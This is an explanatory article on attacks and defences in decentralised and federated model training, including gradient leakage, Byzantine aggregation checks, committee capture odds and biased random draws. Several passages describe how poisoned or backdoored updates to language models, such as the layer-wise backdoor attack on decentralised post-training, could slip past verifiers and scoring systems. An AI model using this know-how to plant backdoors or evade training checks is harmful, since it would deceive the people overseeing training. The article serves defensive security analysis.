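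For simple models, there may be no benefit. Suppose a bank trains a logistic regression on the single payment (3, 5), and the bias gradient falls from 0.20 to 0.15 while the weight gradients fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and from 1.00 to 0.75. Dividing the changes in the weight gradients by the change in the bias gradient gives 0.15/0.05 = 3 and 0.25/0.05 = 5, which is the exact payment. This matters to the banks because logistic regression is a plausible choice for a fraud model. The benefit also disappears for a peer whose neighbours are all corrupted, because the sum for its group is then its own gradient. With four random neighbours, this would happen to only about one honest bank in 18,000.

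### Do the results conflict?

Yu, Li and colleagues present their work as a challenge to Pasquini and colleagues, but the two groups study different protocols and attackers. Pasquini and colleagues consider gossip averaging, where peers may be curious or malicious. Yu, Li and colleagues consider joint optimisation, where colluding peers follow the protocol and an eavesdropper reads every unencrypted message. Both sets of results can be correct, and Yu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make direct comparison difficult.

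The centralised alternatives also differ. Pasquini and colleagues compare a gossip peer with both a federated client, which sees only the global model, and a server that sees each update. In the comparison by Yu, Li and colleagues, the attacker sees every client's gradient in every round, as in federated learning without encryption, or with a corrupted server and no secure aggregation. The secret starting values work much like the random masks in secure aggregation, so the theorem partly compares a masked protocol with an unmasked one. It does not show that joint optimisation leaks less than federated learning with secure aggregation, where the server sees only the sum.

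*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) also finds that decentralised learning generally leaks less in practical scenarios. It derives upper limits on the leakage in each setting and supports them with simulations and attacks. The limits alone don't show which setting leaks less, since a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee lower actual leakage.

For the banks, joint optimisation looks better than sending readable gradients to a curious company, at least for a neural network. It is much less clear that joint optimisation would be safe among rivals that cheat. A malicious bank could send false changes in z to push a neighbour's model in a chosen direction, and the analysis by Yu, Li and colleagues does not cover attackers that break the protocol.

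## Networks in which every peer aggregates one part of the model

*Butterfly all-reduce* splits the work of averaging by parameter. The banks divide the update into one part per bank, and each bank averages one part for everyone. With a hundred banks, each acts as a client for the whole model and a server for a hundredth of it. In gossip averaging, by contrast, each bank combines whole models, but only its own and its neighbours'.

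Suppose three banks have these updates for a model with three parameters:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Bank B | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Bank C | 6 | 0 | 3 |

B and C send their first values to A, which returns the average, 3. B does the same for the second column and C for the third, so all three banks end up with (3, 3, 4), the same result a central server would give. Each bank sends about two updates' worth of data per round, however many banks take part, while a central server for 100 banks would have to send 100 updates' worth.

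The split also changes what an attacker controls. With a single randomly chosen server, the attacker would have a 10% chance of controlling the entire result. In butterfly all-reduce, the ten corrupted banks are certain to control a tenth of the parameters in every round. They also read that tenth of everyone's update, which may be enough to reconstruct data. If a corrupted bank's part contains the weights and bias of a first-layer neuron that responded to only one payment, the bank can recover that payment by the division described earlier.

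### A version that checks the aggregators

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, added checks to butterfly all-reduce for groups that pool their computers to train on public data. They assume that fewer than half of the peers are corrupted and that the attacker chooses them in advance. The corrupted peers may collude and know almost everything, apart from the honest peers' private keys and secret contributions to random draws. A round works as follows:

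1. Each peer computes a gradient on a batch of records that a public random seed selects for it. It cuts the gradient into parts and publishes a hash of each part.
2. It sends each part to the peer responsible for it, which checks the part against the hash.
3. Each aggregator combines the versions of its part by centered clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. The peers jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict, and use it to generate a random direction z.
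5. For every part, each peer publishes one number that helps the others to test the result.
6. The same random number selects validators, each of which recomputes another peer's gradient instead of computing its own for the next round.

The test in step 5 uses a property of centered clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result away from a reference point. Gorbunov and colleagues repeat the clipping, taking each result as the next reference point, until it stops moving. At that point the pulls cancel out. If gᵢ is peer i's version of the part, x is the result and τ is the clipping radius, then

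sum over all i of (gᵢ − x)·min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

Suppose a part has one parameter, three banks send 2, 4 and 9, and τ is 2. The correct result is 4, because the pulls are −2, 0 and 2, which sum to zero. If the aggregator announces 5, the pulls become −2, −1 and 2, and their sum of −1 shows that the result is wrong.

Real parts contain many parameters, so publishing every pull in full would take far too much data. Each peer instead publishes only the inner product of its pull with a random direction z. If the pulls add up to zero, so do these inner products. As with Rajabi and Toorani's tags, an aggregator that knew z in advance could find a false result that passes this check. But the aggregator has to publish the hash of its result before the peers draw z, so if the result is false, the inner products will almost certainly not add up to zero.

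The weakness is that peers can lie about their pulls. An honest aggregator would notice, because it has everyone's version of the part, but a corrupted aggregator is also a client and can lie about its own pull to hide a false result. If it sent the 4 in the example, it can announce 5 and report its pull as 0 instead of −1. The sum is then zero, and only a validator that recomputes the aggregator's gradient can discover the lie.

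### Four kinds of attack

If the server is trusted, a threat model for training needs to cover little more than false gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues list three more kinds of attack, which are possible because the peers in their system also aggregate gradients and police each other.

With clipping, ten of 100 banks that send false gradients can together shift the result by at most τ/10 per round, and each risks a check. If one validator checks one bank per round and all ten attack every round, the chance of catching one in a given round is 10/100 × 90/99, or about 9%. The honest banks would need about 11 rounds on average to catch the first attacker and 280 to catch all ten. This delay is acceptable in a run of many thousands of steps, but an attacker that waits until the last few rounds would probably not be caught.

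**False aggregation.** A corrupted aggregator can change the part of the model it aggregates by more than a client could, but it cannot change other parts this way. If more than half of the peers report that a result is unusually far from their own gradients, all peers check that part again.

**False accusation.** In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, when a validator accuses a peer, all the other peers recompute the disputed gradient and compare it with the published hash. If the accused peer cheated, they ban it and any peer that covered for it. Otherwise they ban the accuser, so an attacker can waste the other peers' time with at most one false accusation per corrupted peer. A corrupted validator can also approve an accomplice without checking its gradient. The other peers can't punish this, but the attacker can't predict when the draw will pair two of its own peers.

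Peers can immediately ban anyone who publicly breaks the protocol, for instance by failing to publish a hash. If a corrupted peer withholds data from only one victim, the victim can't prove it but can demand that the others remove both of them. Honest peers have no reason to make this demand against each other, so each demand removes at least one corrupted peer and at most one honest one. For example, if 10 out of 100 banks are corrupted and one of them uses the rule against an honest bank, the attacker's share falls to 9 out of 98.

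That trade-off works well for volunteers who contribute only computing power. It works less well for the banks, because an attacker could give up one of its ten banks to expel a particular competitor, along with that competitor's data.

### Experiments

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, seven of them corrupted. The corrupted peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them, which usually took less than 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators (an eighth of the computing power). Attacking only once every ten steps let the corrupted peers stay longer but reduced the peak damage. Without an attack, the defence reduced final accuracy by at most 0.6%.

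The competing defences, including centered clipping on a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks. They never removed the attackers, so most of the advantage probably came from the bans.

The second task was to train ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, again with seven corrupted and one validator. In both tasks, recovery took less than a thirtieth of the total training time. In a larger test with 64 machines, 31 of them corrupted, and four validators, the honest peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps. The model caught up with an undisturbed run after about 150 steps. This result is less certain because it comes from a single run for each of two attacks. The ALBERT tests also did not include the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the hardest in the first task.

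All of these attacks used false gradients. The protection against dishonest aggregators and accusers therefore rests on the mathematical analysis.

### Why the data must be public

Validators can recompute a gradient only if they have the records used to compute it. If the data is private, a validator at one bank, for example, would need another bank's payment records, and settling an accusation would require showing them to everyone. Without recomputation, nobody can tell which side of a dispute is wrong.

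The other checks only partly work. A hash still stops a bank from changing its gradient later, and the test with z still catches a false result if all the clients report honestly. But to catch a corrupted aggregator that lies about its own pull, someone would have to inspect its gradient. The same inspection of honest banks would expose their data to reconstruction.

Public data also prevent peers from poisoning the model with invented records, because the seed selects the records they train on. A bank with private data could compute a correct gradient on fictitious payments, and neither recomputation nor a cryptographic proof of the computation would reveal that the payments were fake.

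Differences between honest peers' data also impose a more basic limit. Let δ be the corrupted fraction and ζ² the average squared distance between the honest peers' expected gradients and their mean. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a theorem by He, Karimireddy and Jaggi showing that, for any training method, there are cases in which the remaining error is at least proportional to δζ², even with a trusted server. This is because a poisoned update can look just like an honest one from a bank with unusual customers. Gorbunov and colleagues warn that if the data differ greatly, a corrupted fraction of 1% may be enough to prevent reasonable accuracy.

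### Training runs over the open internet

Several companies now train language models on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. These runs mostly use public text or problems, so others can in principle recompute a contributor's work to check it. Contributors are often paid, and the typical dishonest peer in these threat models wants the money without doing the work.

If anyone can join the network, an attacker can join under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest requiring each newcomer to compute gradients that don't affect the model until it has passed T checks. If an attacker splits one computer equally between two identities, each passes all the checks with probability (1/2)ᵀ. For T = 10, the attacker can expect about 0.002 trusted identities, compared with one if it does all the work for a single identity. An attacker's influence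 is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power. However, a banned attacker can return by doing the work again, and the convergence proofs don't cover this extension.

#### Recomputing the work

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning while giving untrusted peers a very limited role. The peers only generate the model's answers to maths and coding problems, while a trusted cluster computes and combines the updates. With each answer, a peer sends a commitment to some of the model's internal values. A trusted validator recalculates these values from the finished text, up to 100 times faster than the peer could generate it. Other checks target peers that save effort by using a smaller model, stopping early or choosing easy problems. The system penalises and removes peers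 that fail a check.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) shows that malicious answers alone are enough to attack this type of training. It proposes checking how probable each answer is under the shared model, or having another language model judge the answer. These defences stopped up to 100% of the attacks, except for one that used very long answers, and stopping that one requires a length limit. Prime Intellect's checks resemble the first defence.

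Recomputation is harder when peers train the model themselves. Gorbunov and colleagues compare hashes, which works only if two honest machines get exactly the same result. Their ALBERT experiments used identical graphics chips, but machines on the open internet vary. Psyche, a training network described in Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, faces this problem. Even two chips of the same type may round numbers differently, and the differences accumulate over billions of operations. An exact comparison could therefore lead the peers to ban an honest one.

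Nous Research instead has different peers repeat the same work and tests whether their results are similar enough, but calls practical verification "still an open problem". Honest peers fail the test if the tolerance is too strict, but if it is too loose, an attacker can push the model slightly in the same direction every round, as in *A Little Is Enough*.

Gensyn's *Verde* reduces the computation needed to settle a dispute by finding the first operation on which the trainer and the verifier disagree and rerunning only that operation. This also requires honest machines to produce exactly the same results.

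#### Measuring whether an update helps

Templar scores peers' updates without recomputing them exactly. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring system, Gauntlet, which the company used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator measures the model's error on some text before and after applying a peer's update. If the error falls from 2.50 to 2.48, the update scores 0.02. The validator also assigns each peer its own data and checks that the peer's update helps more on those data than on others. A copied update would not have this advantage, so the test discourages both copying and sending the same update under several identities.

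Raynal and Troncoso argued that a participant able to judge updates well could train a good model alone. That objection is much weaker here because the validator has representative data but lacks the computing power to train the model alone.

The validator tested only five peers per round, and the 15 peers with the best scores over time contributed to the average. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a peer can send one bad update before its score falls. They scale all updates to the same length to limit the damage. An update that plants a backdoor could still pass, since it may also reduce the error on ordinary text.

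*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) used Gauntlet to train a much larger model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Anyone with suitable hardware could join, whereas Prime Intellect's earlier INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience admitted only approved participants. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster. Open participation therefore need not ruin a model's performance, although the model could still contain a hidden backdoor.

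In *Covenant-72B*, every peer downloads the selected updates and averages them itself, so no aggregator can falsify the average. This is feasible because the peers compress their updates more than 146-fold. But a validator still decides which peers' updates are included. In the smaller run, the validator with the largest financial deposit chose the 15 contributors for everyone, so it could have left out honest peers, as a corrupted server could.

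#### Duplicating the aggregators' work

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) keeps butterfly all-reduce but assigns each part of the model to two peers. Every possible pair of peers shares one part, so 100 peers would need 4,950 parts. If two partners return different results, at least one is wrong, and a peer that disagrees with nearly all its partners stands out. In an illustration with 50 peers, this exposes ten cheating peers.

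Two corrupted partners can still agree on the same false result. Ten corrupted peers out of 100 would share 45 parts, or 0.9% of the model, compared with the 10% they would control in the plain version. Quinque and colleagues argue that the design prevents such collusion because each peer knows only its own assignments. This seems wrong, since colluding peers could compare their assignments.

#### Peers that hold only some of the layers

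IOTA also divides the model, so that each peer holds only some layers and passes its outputs to the next peer. A false output therefore enters the next peer's calculation before there are any updates for a robust rule to combine. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) place trusted verifiers between the groups of layers to compare each output with a running average of earlier ones. They assume that fewer than half of the peers holding each group of layers are malicious, that honest peers hold the first and last layers, and that only honest peers take part at the start.

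They tested the method with up to 176 peers and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attackers and false alarms, was generally over 90%. The most damaging attacks were the easiest to detect, while weaker ones were sometimes missed.

This is a concern for backdoors, which need not disrupt training. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attacker that holds only one group of middle layers and has no direct access to the text. It trains a backdoored copy of the model beforehand, then gradually introduces the backdoor into its layers during the shared run. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed their test attacks to interrupt training, so their results provide little evidence that the verifiers would catch this attack.

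## How a committee is chosen and how likely attackers are to control it

When the model is divided among the peers, each corrupted bank gets a part of it in every round, whereas an attacker gains nothing from a committee until it holds enough seats. If ten of 100 banks are corrupted, they will hold about a tenth of the seats on a randomly drawn committee on average. An unlucky draw, however, can produce a captured committee, which has enough corrupted members to break its guarantees. That number depends on what the members compute. Franzese and colleagues require an honest majority if the committee only adds secret shares, but fewer than a third of members corrupted if it also multiplies them.

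### The chance of capture in one draw

Suppose the pool of peers is so large that each of the m members is corrupted with probability p, whoever else is on the committee. The binomial formula then gives the chance of exactly k corrupted members:

C(m, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of m. Adding this up for every k above m/2 gives the chance of a corrupted majority. With five members and p = 0.1, it is

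10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or 0.86%.

In a small pool, each corrupted bank that wins a seat leaves fewer corrupted banks to win the others. The hypergeometric formula allows for this. If b of the n peers are corrupted, the chance of exactly k corrupted members is

C(b, k)·C(n − b, m − k) / C(n, m)

*chainBoost* (2024), a design for blockchain markets, accordingly treats the binomial formula as an approximation for large networks. For the 100 banks, it overstates the risk:

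| Members | Binomial approximation | Exact chance of a corrupted majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 11 | 0.030% | 0.0067% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 0 |

The last chance is zero because ten banks can't be a majority of 21, whichever banks are drawn. Nor can they be a third of 31. Both guarantees depend on the attacker controlling no more than ten banks. If it secretly controlled 15, it would win a majority on a committee of 21 in about two draws out of a million.

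### Where 46 and 121 come from

Franzese and colleagues use the binomial formula and aim for a chance of capture below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. They get 46 members for an honest majority and 121 for the one-third limit. Both sizes are consistent with a corrupted fraction of 10%. At that fraction, a committee of 46 has 24 or more corrupted members with probability 8.6 × 10⁻¹³, just under the target. For a committee of 121, the chance of capture is 9.3 × 10⁻¹³, slightly above the target.

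The calculation for a committee of 46 leaves out an even split, with 23 corrupted members and 23 honest ones. This case should probably count as a failure, and including it raises the chance of failure to 8.2 × 10⁻¹², about nine times the target. Franzese and colleagues ask for a corrupted share of less than half. The sharing threshold is half the committee, so 23 corrupted members can't read the updates, but the 23 honest ones can't recover the result without help either. Clients accept whatever most members send, so they would have no majority to follow. An even split therefore threatens correct aggregation and completion of the round, though not confidentiality.

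If ties count as failures, the smallest committee that meets the target has 49 members. Committees with an odd number of members use them more efficiently. A 47th member, for example, rules out ties, but a 48th makes them possible again without making an honest majority any easier to reach.

None of this matters much for the 100 banks. They are too few to form a committee of 121, and they don't need one because a committee of 21 or 31 members is certain to be safe from attacker control.

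### How size grows with the corrupted fraction

A short argument shows how large a committee has to be at other levels of corruption. Write down who is honest and who is corrupted, seat by seat. If p is below one half, any particular pattern with at least half the seats corrupted has a probability of at most (p(1 − p))^(m/2). There are at most 2ᵐ patterns, so the chance of capture, ties included, is at most

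(2·√(p(1 − p)))ᵐ

This is the Chernoff bound for a limit of one half. At 10% corruption the expression in brackets is 0.6, so each extra member cuts the bound by 40%. At 20% it is 0.8, and the cut is only 20%. These are the sizes at which the bound reaches 2⁻⁴⁰:

| Corrupted fraction | Factor per extra member | Members needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 54 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 124 |
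| 30% | 0.92 | 318 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 1,358 |

The bound is slightly pessimistic (54 members instead of 49 at 10%), so it errs on the side of safety. A simplified version can underestimate the risk. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) applies the bound to a network in which almost a third of the nodes are corrupted, then simplifies it to e^(−m/12), although the exponent should be about −m/17. For 240 members, the simplified formula gives a failure chance of 2 × 10⁻⁹, whereas the paper's exact calculation for a network of 4,000 nodes gives up to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

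A one-third limit requires a much larger committee because it leaves less room above the expected share of attackers. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) finds that, with 25% corruption and a looser failure target of 2⁻²⁰, a committee needs 80 members to tolerate just under half being corrupt, but more than 600 to tolerate just under a third. *chainBoost* gives sizes from 2,487 to 18,651 for a failure chance of 10⁻¹⁰. Those sizes fit a one-third limit with 25% and 30% corruption, so five more percentage points of corruption make the committee over seven times as large.

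Claims about small committees are hard to judge without the constants, because a committee size that grows slowly can still start large. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) arranges up to a million peers in a tree of committees whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of peers. It allows just under a quarter of the peers to be corrupted. Near that level, the Chernoff bound gives a committee size of about 1,600 members if the probability that corrupted members reach one third of a committee is to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

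Using many committees also gives the attacker more chances. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) splits users into separate committees, each of which handles its own users' data, so capturing any one of them exposes some users. A million peers would fill about 21,700 committees of 46. If the attacker corrupts 10% of the peers, the chance that it captures at least one committee is at most about two in 100 million, which is 21,700 times the chance for a single committee.

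### Room for members that drop out

An honest member that loses its connection can hand the majority to the attacker. To allow for a dropout rate q among honest members, Franzese and colleagues lower the limit on the corrupted share from 1/2 to (1 − q)/2 and choose a larger committee to match:

| Honest members that drop out | Size for an honest majority | Size for fewer than a third corrupted |
|---|---|---|
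| none | 46 | 121 |
| 5% | 53 | 157 |
| 10% | 60 | 218 |
| 15% | 69 | 326 |

With 10% dropout, the limit on corrupted members is 45%, or 27 out of 60. If three of the 33 honest members drop out, the remaining 30 still outnumber the attacker's 27.

The secret-sharing threshold must also drop. With a threshold of half the 60 seats, recovering a value would take 31 shares, and the corrupted members could block the round by withholding theirs. A threshold between 27 and 29 lets the 30 honest members finish alone and still prevents the attacker from reading anything.

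Sun and colleagues also add spare members to each committee. This works when phones lose their connections at random, but an attacker who can choose which members to disconnect needs a separate analysis, because every member lost will then be honest.

### Drawing again every round

A risk that looks tolerable for one draw may not be tolerable for a whole training run. With five members and 20% corruption, the attacker captures a committee 5.8% of the time. Over 100 independent draws, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

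1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7%

With 10% corruption, the banks would face a lower risk, but it would still be high over many rounds. A committee of five gives attackers a 0.66% chance of control per round, which becomes 49% over 100 rounds and 99.9% over 1,000. Franzese and colleagues expect training to take at least 1,000 rounds. With their committee of 46, the total chance over 1,000 draws is about one in a billion. Keeping that total below 2⁻⁴⁰ would require a chance of about 2⁻⁵⁰ per round, which raises the committee size given by the Chernoff bound at 10% corruption from 54 to 68.

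Keeping the first committee for the whole run would not change the expected number of captured rounds, which is about six in 100 in the five-member example. But a fixed committee gives the attacker a 6% chance of controlling every round and a 94% chance of controlling none, whereas redrawing the committee makes a few captured rounds almost certain.

Redrawing small committees has the same confidentiality drawback as rotating the leader in Swarm Learning. An attacker who controls the committee for one round can read every bank's update, and later honest committees can't undo the leak. Because the banks' customers don't change much between rounds, one round may expose a good part of what all the rounds together would.

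Later training rounds can repair damage to the model, but less reliably than in the experiments of Gorbunov and colleagues, where the honest peers banned the attackers. Here, the attacker's banks stay in the pool after the next committee is drawn, and a committee that the attacker controls can do more harm than a client that sends poisoned updates.

An attacker who controls the committee in one round can also endanger the next round's data by returning a model with the kind of threshold layer that Fowl and colleagues designed. If the next committee correctly computed a plain sum and sent it to all the banks, the attacker could extract a payment record from the sum, even if every member of that committee were honest.

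### Tampering with the draw

All these probabilities assume that the attacker can't influence p or the draw, but Sybils raise p. In a large pool, raising corruption from 10% to 20% increases the chance of capturing a committee of 46 by a factor of more than a million, to about one in 800,000. In the earlier example, the attacker registers 80 fictitious banks and controls 90 of 180, so it would capture any committee with an odd number of members half the time. No committee size helps at that point, so registration has to be controlled before committee size is calculated.

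#### Refusing to reveal a number

Franzese and colleagues draw the committee by commit and reveal, in which every bank commits to a random number before any bank reveals one. They describe this as secure if at least one peer behaves honestly. One honest peer's number stops an attacker from predicting the result when it commits, but a corrupted peer that reveals last can work out who would be selected and refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the result.

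Their description doesn't say what happens after a bank refuses to reveal its number, which determines how serious this is. If the others carry on without the missing number, ten corrupted banks can each reveal or refuse, giving the attacker 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible committees to choose from. If the banks that refuse stay eligible and there are five seats, the attacker will control at least one of these committees 99.9% of the time. Larger committees are also unsafe if the pool is large. With 1,000 corrupted peers, the attacker can try as many combinations as its computers can handle before the deadline. Capturing a committee of 46 takes about 1.2 trillion attempts on average, which is feasible, so the target of 2⁻⁴⁰ is far too weak against an attacker who can retry offline.

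Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no exchange of messages removes the problem in general. Without an honest majority, an attacker can bias a coin flip of r rounds by an amount of order 1/r. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) states that this applies when the honest parties must always produce a result, even after they catch a cheat. If they may give up, one honest peer is enough to keep a completed draw unpredictable, but the attacker can keep stopping draws it dislikes. The claim by Franzese and colleagues is therefore too strong for a protocol that has to finish.

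Their protocol assumes that most peers are honest, and *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) notes that completely fair draws are possible under that assumption. Commit and reveal is not completely fair on its own, but each bank could also secret-share its number among all 100 banks when it commits, so that any 50 of them can recover it. Ten corrupted banks then couldn't read the numbers early, and the 90 honest banks could open the number of any bank that refused to reveal it.

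Fair draws also need a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. *Characterization of Secure Multiparty Computation Without Broadcast* (2021) proves that without one, an attacker who controls a third of the parties can almost completely determine the result of a shared coin toss.

Gorbunov and colleagues suggest banning every peer that refuses and starting again. This nearly eliminates the bias, though they say it does so completely. An attacker with ten banks and a five-seat committee could have one bank refuse and be banned after each bad draw, until it had only three left. Its total chance of capturing the committee would rise from 0.66% to about 1.9%, but it would lose most of its banks. The rule is harsher on honest banks, because a lost connection looks the same as a refusal.

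#### Draws without hidden numbers

*MPC for Tech Giants (GMPC)* (2022) uses *Feige's lightest-bin protocol*, which needs no commitments. Each peer publicly picks one of several bins, and the peers in the bin with the fewest members become the committee. An attacker can wait to see which bins the honest peers pick, but crowding corrupted peers into one bin makes that bin less likely to be chosen. A peer that refuses to pick only gives up its chance of joining the committee. However, the proven guarantee requires large committees. With 10,000 peers, 10% of them corrupted, it takes committees of up to about 350 members to bring the bound on the probability of a corrupted majority below 2⁻⁴⁰.

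Sun and colleagues take their randomness from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular times. This is simple and leaves the peers nothing to withhold, but they have to trust whoever runs the beacon. Touat and colleagues instead have the peers agree on a seed, but guarantee randomness for only about two thirds of its bits. The rest may not be random, so the safety margin has to allow for an attacker who influences them.

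The 100 banks can avoid most of these difficulties by seating 21 committee members, because even an attacker who controlled the draw would get only ten seats.

### Attackers who wait for the list of members

An adaptive attacker can wait until the committee is drawn and then corrupt its members. In a pool of 10,000 peers with a committee of 46, it needs to corrupt only 24 members, or 0.24% of the pool. For the banks, a committee of 21 will typically include two of the attacker's. Corrupting nine more members would give it a majority. Knocking nine honest members offline would stop the round, since the ten honest members left couldn't recover a result that needs 11 shares.

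How long an attacker has to hack nine banks depends on the design, and doing it within one round would probably be difficult. Touat and colleagues draw their committees once, from a seed that lets anyone work out the membership, and use them for every later operation. Their proof assumes that the attacker picks its targets before the protocol starts. Without that assumption, the attacker would have the whole training run to try to compromise one committee.

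*DICE* (2026), a system for adapting pretrained models, has a partial remedy. Its committees of randomly selected validators vote on disputed results. If some members have revealed themselves by voting and the committee then has to judge a new version of the input, the system draws a new committee. This protects later votes but not a vote already under way.

#### Members who select themselves in secret

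In the Algorand blockchain, each participant checks privately whether it is on the committee, so there is no list of members for an attacker to target in advance. The participant uses its secret key to apply a *verifiable random function* to a public seed. The output looks random and nobody can compute it without the key, but it comes with a proof that anyone can check. If the output falls below a set value, the participant is on the committee. It attaches the proof to its message, so an attacker can identify it only after it has sent the message. Participants have to register their keys before the seed is known. Otherwise, an attacker could generate keys until one was selected.

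Ethereum uses the same idea to choose the validators that combine other validators' votes. According to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, each validator computes a verifiable random number and is selected if that number is divisible by another number. If others couldn't verify the number, every validator would have a reason to claim it was selected, to make sure that at least one combined message included its own vote.

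Secret selection makes the committee's size random. If 10,000 peers each have a one in 200 chance of being selected, the committee will have 50 members on average, but often fewer than 43 or more than 57. Secret selection requires larger committees than a public draw of a fixed number, because the protocol has to fix its thresholds without knowing the exact size and corrupted peers who are selected can stay silent.

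A bigger difficulty for collaborative learning is that members must receive secret shares before they can do anything. In the protocol of Franzese and colleagues, clients send shares to named members, who then exchange several messages. Once a member sends its first message, it is exposed for the rest of the computation.

"You Only Speak Once", a model of secure computation that Gentry, Halevi and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits each role to a single message. The other parties encrypt their shares to a role without knowing which machine holds it. That machine decrypts the shares, computes its output, sends one message containing the output and encrypted shares for the next set of roles, and erases its secrets. An attacker who then breaks into the machine finds nothing useful. Every step needs a new hidden committee, large enough that attackers are unlikely to control it. A complex robust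 aggregation rule could need many steps, so this approach is better suited to simple sums.

Erasing committee members' secrets doesn't hide who the members were. *Secret Quorums* (2024) keeps members anonymous even after they finish, for systems in which an attacker could target them after they speak but before their messages have reached enough honest participants. This relies on passing messages anonymously, and an observer who can match the timing of network traffic may still identify the members. Hiding them would be even harder with 100 well-known banks and a fifth of them on the committee.

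### Lot, stake or score

The draws so far give every peer the same chance. Systems can instead weight peers by *stake*, usually money they have deposited, or by a *score* for past behaviour. Biscotti uses stake and BFLC uses scores. The capture formulas still apply approximately, but p becomes the attacker's share of the weight.

Choosing members by stake removes the benefit of Sybils, because splitting a deposit among 80 fictitious banks doesn't enlarge it. But if the attacker's ten banks hold 30% of all deposits, a committee of 54 is no longer large enough, and the Chernoff bound gives 318. *Fait Accompli Committee Selection* (2023) treats this trade-off between committee size and the risk of over-representing corrupt stake as a basic problem for such systems. Stake also measures wealth, which has no obvious connection to whether a bank will spy on its competitors.

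Reputation scores are at least meant to measure honesty. Abed and colleagues choose each round's leader with a verifiable random function, giving each participant a chance proportional to its reputation. They don't always choose the participant with the highest reputation, because it could monopolise the role and re-centralise the network. It would also be an easy target, since everyone would know the next leader in advance.

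A score helps only if corrupted peers score worse than honest ones. The attacker's ten banks would have 5% of the weight if they had half the average honest score, but 18% if they behaved well until they had twice that average. Scores based on updates are particularly unreliable for protecting confidentiality, because a bank can send excellent updates for years while waiting for a committee seat that lets it read the other banks' updates.

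The lottery's seed also needs protection. Abed and colleagues use the previous block's hash as the seed, so a corrupted leader that had any freedom over its block's contents could try different versions until the hash favoured an accomplice.

For the banks, an equal lottery among licensed institutions looks like the best choice. Licensing already protects against Sybils, and because ten attackers cannot capture a committee of 21, choosing members by deposit or score could not make it safer.

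## Committees that read updates and vote on them

The simplest committees read each update, score it and vote on whether to add it to the model. This lets peers filter out poisoned updates without a server, but it also lets every member vote dishonestly and try to reconstruct other peers' data.

### BFLC

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, describe a system called BFLC, which runs on a blockchain open only to approved peers. A round works as follows:

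1. The peers outside the committee train the current model and send their updates to the committee.
2. Each member tests every update on its own records and reports the accuracy as a score.
3. The median of the members' scores becomes the update's final score.
4. Once enough updates have qualified, the committee combines them and publishes the new model.
5. The peers with the highest scores form the next committee. Members can't serve twice in a row.

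Li and colleagues argue that an honest majority on the first committee keeps attackers off every later one. They reason that a poisoned update needs the support of more than half the members, who were the top scorers of the previous round. Attackers could become top scorers only if an earlier committee had a corrupted majority, and starting with an honest majority prevents this.

This argument assumes that corrupted peers always send bad updates and that honest members recognise them. A corrupted peer can instead send honest updates until it wins a seat. Li and colleagues analyse this attack by treating the selection of members as a random draw, which assumes that all peers perform about equally well. They plot the chance that attackers win a majority of seats, and it stays close to zero unless more than half of the peers are corrupted.

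The plot is for 1,000 active peers. If 20% of them sit on the committee, attackers who control 30% of the peers have less than a one in 100 billion chance of winning a majority of the 200 seats. But in the paper's attack experiment, only 90 of the 900 devices are active in each round, so a 20% committee has 18 seats. If 27 of the 90 are corrupted, they have about a 1.1% chance of winning a majority, which is at least ten seats. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is about two in three.

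Attackers who capture the committee for one round may be able to keep control of it, even though choosing members by score was meant to keep attackers out. If ten of the 27 attackers sit on the committee, they can give top scores to the other 17, who then take 17 of the 18 seats in the next round and can do the same for their successors. Li and colleagues point out that old models remain on the blockchain, so the peers can return to one from before the attack, but only if someone notices the attack.

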